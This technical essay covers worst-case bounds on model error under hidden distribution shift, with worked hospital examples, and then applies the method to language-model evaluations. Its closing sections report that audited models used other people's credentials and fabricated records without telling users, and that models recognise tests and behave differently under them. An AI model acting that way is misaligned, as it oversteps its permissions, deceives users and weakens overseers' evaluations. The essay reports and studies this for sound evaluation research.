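#### The sharp bounds of 2026

Asiaee and colleagues limit the outcomes instead of the hidden variable. Among people with the same recorded traits and the same treatment, how common each outcome is can change only by a factor between 1/Γ and Γ (they write Λ for Γ). Any shift that satisfies the limit on a hidden variable also satisfies this one, because the factor for an outcome is an average of z over the people who have that outcome, and z is always between 1/Γ and Γ.

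In the most extreme population, every outcome on one side of a threshold provably gets the weight Γ and every outcome on the other side gets 1/Γ. A computer can therefore find the bounds by sorting the outcomes. The bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower interval would be valid under the same assumptions.

With a model's loss in place of the trial's outcome, this leads back to the worst-group search. The weights must average 1, so if losses vary continuously, the share of cases with weight Γ must be 1/(Γ + 1). At each set of recorded values, the result is

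worst-case loss = (1/Γ) · average loss + (1 − 1/Γ) · average loss in the worst 1/(Γ + 1) of cases

When Γ = 2, the worst-case loss is the midpoint between the average loss and the average over the worst third. For the healthy tested patients, the average error rate is 25% and the rate in the worst third is 75%, so the worst-case error rate is 50%.

Asiaee and colleagues also define a tipping point, the smallest Γ at which a trial's conclusion could fail. For the patient table, the equivalent is the smallest Γ at which the error could reach 20%, which is about 1.78. In their simulations, the bounds contained the true effect as often as they should when the real shift stayed within the limit set by Γ, but a user would not know whether it had.

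#### Limiting the average change

A cap on every weight can give a very loose upper bound when a rare trait becomes more common. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has an unrecorded condition, that the model always misclassifies these patients, and that their share is 2% elsewhere. The model's error rate rises only from 12.2% to 13.9%. But these patients have a weight of 20, so the cap Γ must be at least 20. With Γ = 20, the upper bound on the error rate is 96%, because any other misclassified patient can also have a weight of up to 20.

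Jin and colleagues make this objection to the usual sensitivity models for treatment effects. In one of their examples, a normally distributed hidden variable influences who gets a treatment, and no finite Γ is large enough because its extreme values have extreme effects on the odds. They propose limiting the average size of the distortion instead, using a divergence such as KL. For the rare condition, the KL divergence is only 0.041 nats. If the analyst allows a divergence of that size in each of the four groups, the upper bound is about 21%, which is still too high but much more informative than 96%. But again, few clinicians could say whether 0.041 nats is plausible.

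#### Tilting the outcome

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, deal with predictive models directly, and they knew of no earlier work that did so for performance in a new population. In their setting, the new hospital can supply its patients' records but not their diagnoses. Their model relaxes the usual assumption that the relation between inputs and disease is the same at both hospitals. It does so with one number, here called δ because it is a shift in log-odds (they call it η):

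odds of disease at the new hospital = e^δ × odds at the old one, for patients with the same inputs

The analyst uses a given δ to reweight the old patients' diagnoses, then averages the resulting losses over the new hospital's inputs. Without diagnoses from the new hospital, the analyst can't estimate δ, so Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing its range based on which disease rates are plausible there.

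Suppose the analyst knows only that 54% of Eastfield's patients get the test. With δ = 0, the estimated error is 14.2%. The analyst then considers every δ that puts Eastfield's disease rate between 10% and 30%, which seems generous, since the true rate is 20%. The estimates run only from 14.2% to 15.0%, all below the true error of 17.0%.

A single δ moves the odds of disease in the same direction for everybody. At Eastfield, however, the odds fall by 60% among tested patients, because doctors test more healthy people, and rise by 60% among untested ones. A narrow range from a tilt is therefore only as trustworthy as the assumption that everyone's odds move in the same direction. Letting δ differ between the two groups would remove that assumption, but it would add a second number that the data can't determine. The cap on z covers such a case even if the analyst didn't anticipate its form.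 With only the test order recorded, Γ = 1.3 allows errors up to 18.4% at Eastfield.

### Choosing the sensitivity parameter

Nie and colleagues recommend reporting bounds for a wide range of Γ and asking experts which values are realistic. They also mention a suggestion by Imbens (2003) to use the recorded variables as benchmarks, by treating one as hidden and finding the Γ needed to account for it.

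Eastfield orders the test for 50% of its healthy patients and the first hospital for 20%, so tested patients are 2.5 times as common among Eastfield's healthy patients, which requires Γ = 2.5. At Westbrook, untested patients make up 50% of the sick, compared with 30% at the first hospital, which requires a Γ of about 1.7. If a hidden variable differed between hospitals about as much as testing does, the upper bound for the patient table would be between 18.9% and 26.5%.

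This is probably too pessimistic, because the bound assumes that the hidden trait coincides with the model's errors as closely as the cap allows, and testing coincides with them less closely than that. Among healthy patients, the error rate is only 20 points higher with a test than without one. Testing rises by 30 points and 80% of patients are healthy, so Eastfield's error is 4.8 points higher than the first hospital's (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.80). A fairer comparison therefore uses two numbers, one for how much the hidden variable changes and one for how strongly it affects errors. Asiaee and colleagues describe a method by Huang (2024) that does something similar for treatment effects, using a correlation and a measure of explained variation.

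Such comparisons make a choice of Γ easier to defend, but a hidden variable may not behave like a recorded one. Hospitals tend to record what they consider important, so hidden variables might have weaker effects on average. But a hidden variable can also cause errors for years, because staff are less likely to notice the problem and correct it.

Data from more hospitals don't necessarily determine the worst-case loss either. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study linear models in which something hidden affects both the inputs and the outcome, and populations differ through shifts in the inputs. Even with several training populations, the data may be consistent with many different worst-case losses if the new population can shift in ways that the earlier ones didn't. They take the largest of the worst-case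 losses that fit the data. In experiments with gene-expression data, their method's advantage over existing methods grew as more of the test data came from unfamiliar conditions.

### How often the relation changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how common changed relations are, using five datasets from the US census and records of taxi trips and road accidents. They trained models in one place or year and tested them in another. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of training and test populations.

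To explain each fall, Liu and colleagues split it into the same two parts as before, a different mix of inputs and a changed relation between inputs and outcome. They used a method introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), which measures the second part on a mix of inputs that are common in both populations. In their introduction, they attribute 80% of the 169 falls mainly to changed relations, but in their results section the figure is 87%.

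They chose seven pairs to illustrate the range. For each pair, they tested 22 algorithms in 200 configurations each. They used R² to measure how well accuracy in the old population predicted accuracy in the new one, with 1 meaning a perfect linear prediction.

| Task and change of population | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
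| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues found so few natural cases in which the mix of inputs dominated that they constructed the last pair by resampling Californians by age. The only natural case of this kind in the table is a change over time. When the relation changed, accuracy in the old population was usually a poor guide to which model would do best in the new one.

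A search over only the inputs keeps the relation fixed, so it would have missed the main cause of most of these drops. But the 80% doesn't apply to distribution shifts in general, because the count includes only pairs with a large drop, and all five datasets are tables of social or traffic data. Liu and colleagues expect changed relations to be rarer for images and text, where people usually assign the label by looking at the same input the model gets.

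A "changed relation" can also come from a change in whom doctors test alone, as the split of Eastfield's extra error showed. An analyst who had put disease and testing into S and F would have covered that change. The 80% therefore overstates how often a well-chosen search would fail, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Missing variables can produce the same effect, and Liu and colleagues suspect that such variables explain most of what they found. In their best example, the income model's accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When they added a census variable on how well people speak English, it fell only from 81.8% to 79.7%, so that one missing variable had apparently caused about eight points of the ten-point drop. They describe this case study as a heuristic illustration, but it suggests that one practical response to a suspected hidden variable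 is to start recording it. The variable can then be included in S, and the search can be used to measure how much it matters.

### Hidden groups in medical images

A chest X-ray shows many things that the hospital's database does not record. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for unrecorded groups of cases within a single label. A model may do much worse on these groups than its average performance suggests.

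Their clearest example is a model that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared with 0.87 overall. (If the model had to distinguish both groups from the same negative images, the overall figure should be about 0.91, so the three numbers may not cover exactly the same images.)

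Four-fifths of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain, so the model's average performance on them mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill. They made up one-fifth of the positive cases in the test set, but would make up all of them in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet. Reweighting the test set by diagnosis, age or sex might not have revealed the effect of this shift.

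The researchers compared three ways to look for hidden groups. One is to have experts list the important subtypes in advance and label the test set with them. A hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, those through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all fractures and about seven of the twelve that the model missed. This approach can find only the subtypes that experts think to list.

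An expert can also look through the model's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the chest drains. This takes less work because the errors show where to look, but the expert may miss a rare pattern.

They also tried an automatic method that groups images by the model's internal representation and compares the groups' error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person examining the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the method hardly separated the known subtypes.

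That collection also illustrates the problem of wrong labels. The model's AUROC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 for all abnormalities. But the original labels marked only 60% of the cases with degenerative disease as abnormal, so an unknown part of the model's apparent weakness came from the labels.

Later work has also tried to find hidden groups without relying on recorded attributes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) does so because clinically important failures don't always line up with the attributes developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a problem with grouping images by a model's internal representation. Training encourages a network to ignore features irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a scanner produced the image. If those differences cause errors, the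 representation may no longer contain the information needed to separate the affected images from the rest.

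## Applying the method to language-model evaluations

Developers test a language model, which generates text in reply to text, on a fixed list of prompts and score each reply. Each prompt is then a case with a loss, so the formulas for reweighting and worst groups still apply. The first hospital recorded who was sick and who got the test, but a prompt, like a chest X-ray, contains far more than anybody has recorded about it. Prompts often come without a field for topic, language or difficulty, and somebody has to assign these attributes before the analyst can put them into S or F.

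One useful attribute to assign to each prompt is the type of harm it could lead to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 on standard safety tests. In multi-turn tests, however, the newer model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. If more users asked about surveillance, Claude Opus 5.5's safety record could get worse even though the two models have similar averages.

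Difficulty, unlike prompt length, requires judgement. If an analyst calls a prompt difficult because the evaluated model failed on it, S will contain the model's error, and the search will return the record-level figure. It is better to judge difficulty by how people or other models did on the same prompt.

### When another model assigns the labels

When there are thousands of prompts, analysts often use a second language model to assign the labels, and its mistakes distort the estimated conditional loss. Suppose that a tenth of all prompts are about medicine, and that the evaluated model is wrong on 50% of these and 5% of the rest. The labelling model labels 80% of the medical prompts as medical, but also 5% of the others. It therefore labels 125 of every 1,000 prompts as medical, and 45 of those are about something else. The evaluated model's error rate on the 125 is 33.8%, so a search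 at a = 0.1 reports that figure instead of 50%.

If labelling mistakes are unrelated to the evaluated model's errors, they tend to make the reported worst-case loss lower than the true one, because they mix easy prompts into the hard groups and hard prompts into the easy ones. The analyst can undo this by having people check a sample of the labels. In the example, they would find that 64% of the prompts labelled medical really are medical, as are 2.3% of the others. The error rates in the two labelled groups are 33.8% and 6.0%, which gives two equations for the two true rates:

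0.64 · x + 0.36 · y = 33.8%

0.023 · x + 0.977 · y = 6.0%

The solution is x = 50% and y = 5%, apart from rounding.

The labelling model's mistakes may also be related to the evaluated model's errors, especially if the two models are similar. A labelling model might put every prompt it finds confusing into a category called "other", and the evaluated model might fail on the same prompts. The high error rate in that category would be real, but a developer could not infer its cause from the category's name.

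### How evenly a score is spread

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) has an arbitrary mix of topics. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony for how evenly a model's performance spreads over a benchmark's subdomains. They group questions for which the evaluated model gives similar probabilities to possible answers, then compute its accuracy in each group. Each of the k groups gets a number p:

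p ∝ (group's share of the questions) × exp(−[(group's accuracy − average accuracy) / b]²)

Harmony = −Σ p · log p / log k

The values of p add up to 1, and b depends on how much accuracy typically varies between groups. Harmony is 1 if the groups are equally large and equally accurate, and it approaches 0 if one group dominates.

The groups only partly match human categories. On high-school questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, their agreement with the true subjects was 55 on a scale where 0 means chance and 100 means a perfect match. The other grouping methods in the comparison all scored lower. Repeating the main analysis with groups based only on the questions' text changed the Harmony scores by 0.11 on average, but benchmarks that had scored high tended to still score high.

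Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2). They then rebalanced each benchmark by removing 5% to 50% of its questions, mostly ones very similar to others, and removed more where Harmony was low. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ, but often changed by more than chance would explain on those with low Harmony, such as the biomedical test PubMedQA. The pattern was the same when they removed an equal share from every benchmark, so the larger cuts to low-Harmony benchmarks were not its only cause.

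Removing half the questions gives the rest a weight of 2, which is within the cap for a = 0.5, so these results show that a moderate reweighting can change a published score. But the researchers chose the questions for balance, so the changes don't show how far a harmful reweighting could lower the score.

Harmony also cannot replace a worst-case loss, because b grows with the differences between groups and the measure therefore barely depends on how large they are. Suppose two models average 70% accuracy on five equally common topics. One scores 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74%, and the other scores 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Both have a Harmony of 0.87, but their accuracies on their worst topics are 66% and 50%. A model that is equally accurate on two topics gets a Harmony of only 0.47 if one topic makes up 90% of the questions, even though changing the mix of topics would not affect its accuracy.

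The paper's accuracy tables are more useful for a search. In college physics, which has 102 questions in seven groups, Qwen3-8B answers 57.8% correctly and Qwen3-14B answers 69.6%. If topic can shift and a = 0.5, the tables imply a worst-case accuracy of about 40% for Qwen3-8B, a drop of about 18 points, and about 60% for Qwen3-14B, a drop of about 10. These estimates have standard errors of about 7 points, and they overstate the losses somewhat because the same answers are used to identify the worst groups and to measure accuracy on them.

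Results for single groups are even less reliable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that the small Qwen3-4B beats Qwen3-14B on electromagnetism, by 83% to 67%. That group has only six questions, so the two models differ by one correct answer.

### Sample size

Many language-model tests are too small for a search over rare groups. With 500 prompts and a = 0.1, the worst group has 50 prompts, which is also the effective sample size. If the model gets half of them right, the standard error is

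√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. For a standard error of 2 points in the worst tenth, the analyst would need about 6,250 prompts. The number of distinct questions matters too, because ten versions of one question give less information than ten unrelated questions.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 ways of wording a task's instructions on five random subsets of each of two benchmarks, using three models. The average rank correlation between subsets ranged from 0.28 to 0.76 across models and benchmarks with 50 questions per subset, and from 0.60 to 0.91 with 200. For one model, a different wording ranked first on each of the five 200-question subsets of MMLU. An analyst who picks the wording with the best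 result on a worst group of 50 questions should expect the choice to be similarly unstable.

Adding easily obtained information, such as another model's judgement of each answer, can make estimates from a small labelled sample more accurate. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses this information to estimate how a model's performance varies with an attribute of the prompt, which amounts to estimating the conditional loss. In a test on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions, its estimator had a mean squared error of 0.0039 with 50 labelled items. The ordinary estimator's error was 0.0182 with 50 items and 0.0032 with 200. Adding the auxiliary signals therefore reduced the error in this test nearly as much as quadrupling the labelled sample, although several other ways of using them made the estimates worse.

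*Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) looks for system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, that work well for the worst-served group of users. It groups users by the language of their question, how they frame it, and signs that they know little about health or finance. Scores for the worst-served group were clearly below average, and signs of low knowledge had the strongest and most consistent effect across five models.

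The groups in that work come from a list drawn up in advance. No published study seems to have evaluated a language model with the debiased search over all groups of a given size, so there is little evidence on how well the search works on these models.

### Rewording a question

People can ask the same question in many ways, but a benchmark usually contains only one wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They kept the answer options and their order unchanged, then tested 34 models.

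Most models did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on typical mixtures of wordings, and one scored lower. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording, though these figures may not cover the same set of questions. On average, models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark.

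Reweighting the original questions could not have revealed this drop, because the new wordings lie outside the evaluation set's support. Once the analyst adds them, wording becomes a recorded variable that can go into S, with the question itself in F. At a = 1/6, the search can then select the worst of the six wordings for every question. Each question has only one correct answer, so a model whose answer changes with the wording must get at least one wording wrong, and that question counts as an error. The average model's worst-case error is therefore at least 15% to 30%. This is a harsh test, because real users don't all choose the worst wording.

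Some of the drop may have other causes. GPT-4o mini may have changed the meaning of some questions, and the researchers still planned to check its work by hand. The models may also have seen the original questions in training, which would inflate their original scores. Older benchmarks did tend to show more drops, as memorisation would predict, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

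### When the test finds no failures

A developer hopes to see no serious failures, such as a model giving usable instructions for a weapon. If there are none, every loss is 0, and so is every weighted average of the losses. The search then returns a worst-case loss of 0 for any S, F and a. The standard error of this estimate is also 0, so the usual confidence interval has zero width, as if the estimate were certain.

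The analyst should instead ask what failure rate could plausibly have produced no failures. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of none in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, which is the 95% upper limit. All of those failures could come from one tenth of the prompts, so the rate in a worst tenth could be about 3%, and in a worst hundredth about 30%. In general,

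upper limit for a worst group ≈ 3 / (a · n)

To show that the rate is below 0.1% in every tenth of the population, a developer would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

If the developer already suspects a particular tenth, sampling it more heavily reduces the total number of prompts needed to test it. Suppose that half of the 1,000 prompts come from that tenth. Giving each of these 500 prompts a weight of 0.2 and each of the others a weight of 1.8 makes the set represent the original population. If none of the 500 leads to a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in the suspected tenth is 0.6% instead of 3%.

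Another option is a graded loss that also counts near misses, such as a reply that gives some dangerous details but not enough to act on. The search can then find the prompts where near misses are most common. This helps only if serious failures tend to occur on the same kinds of prompts.

### Users who search for failures

An ordinary test set contains prompts that somebody chose before seeing the model's replies. A user who wants a harmful answer can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again. Even if each attempt independently had only a 0.3% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded, and real attackers also learn from their failures.

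A small retained share doesn't represent such a user well. Someone who has found one prompt that works can send it every time, which puts unlimited weight on a single case that may not be in the evaluation set. Finding such prompts takes an active search. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls this kind of search adversarial auditing and treats it as separate from fixed tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's audits found models that had used other people's credentials to complete tasks and had fabricated records without telling the user.

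### The model is always under test

Every case in an evaluation set also comes from a test, and a language model may recognise this and behave differently. Infobae reports that in a study OpenAI's report draws on, six models mentioned being evaluated in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real cases.

Reweighting can't turn test cases into real ones. Even if an analyst gives more weight to the cases where the model didn't mention a test, the model may have recognised the test in some of them without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this problem.

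It is also hard to guess whether the test makes a model look better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the study behind OpenAI's figures, found that all six models did worse in the safety test than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. To measure the gap, Hsu and Arnesen needed records from real use, which they could match to the test cases only approximately.
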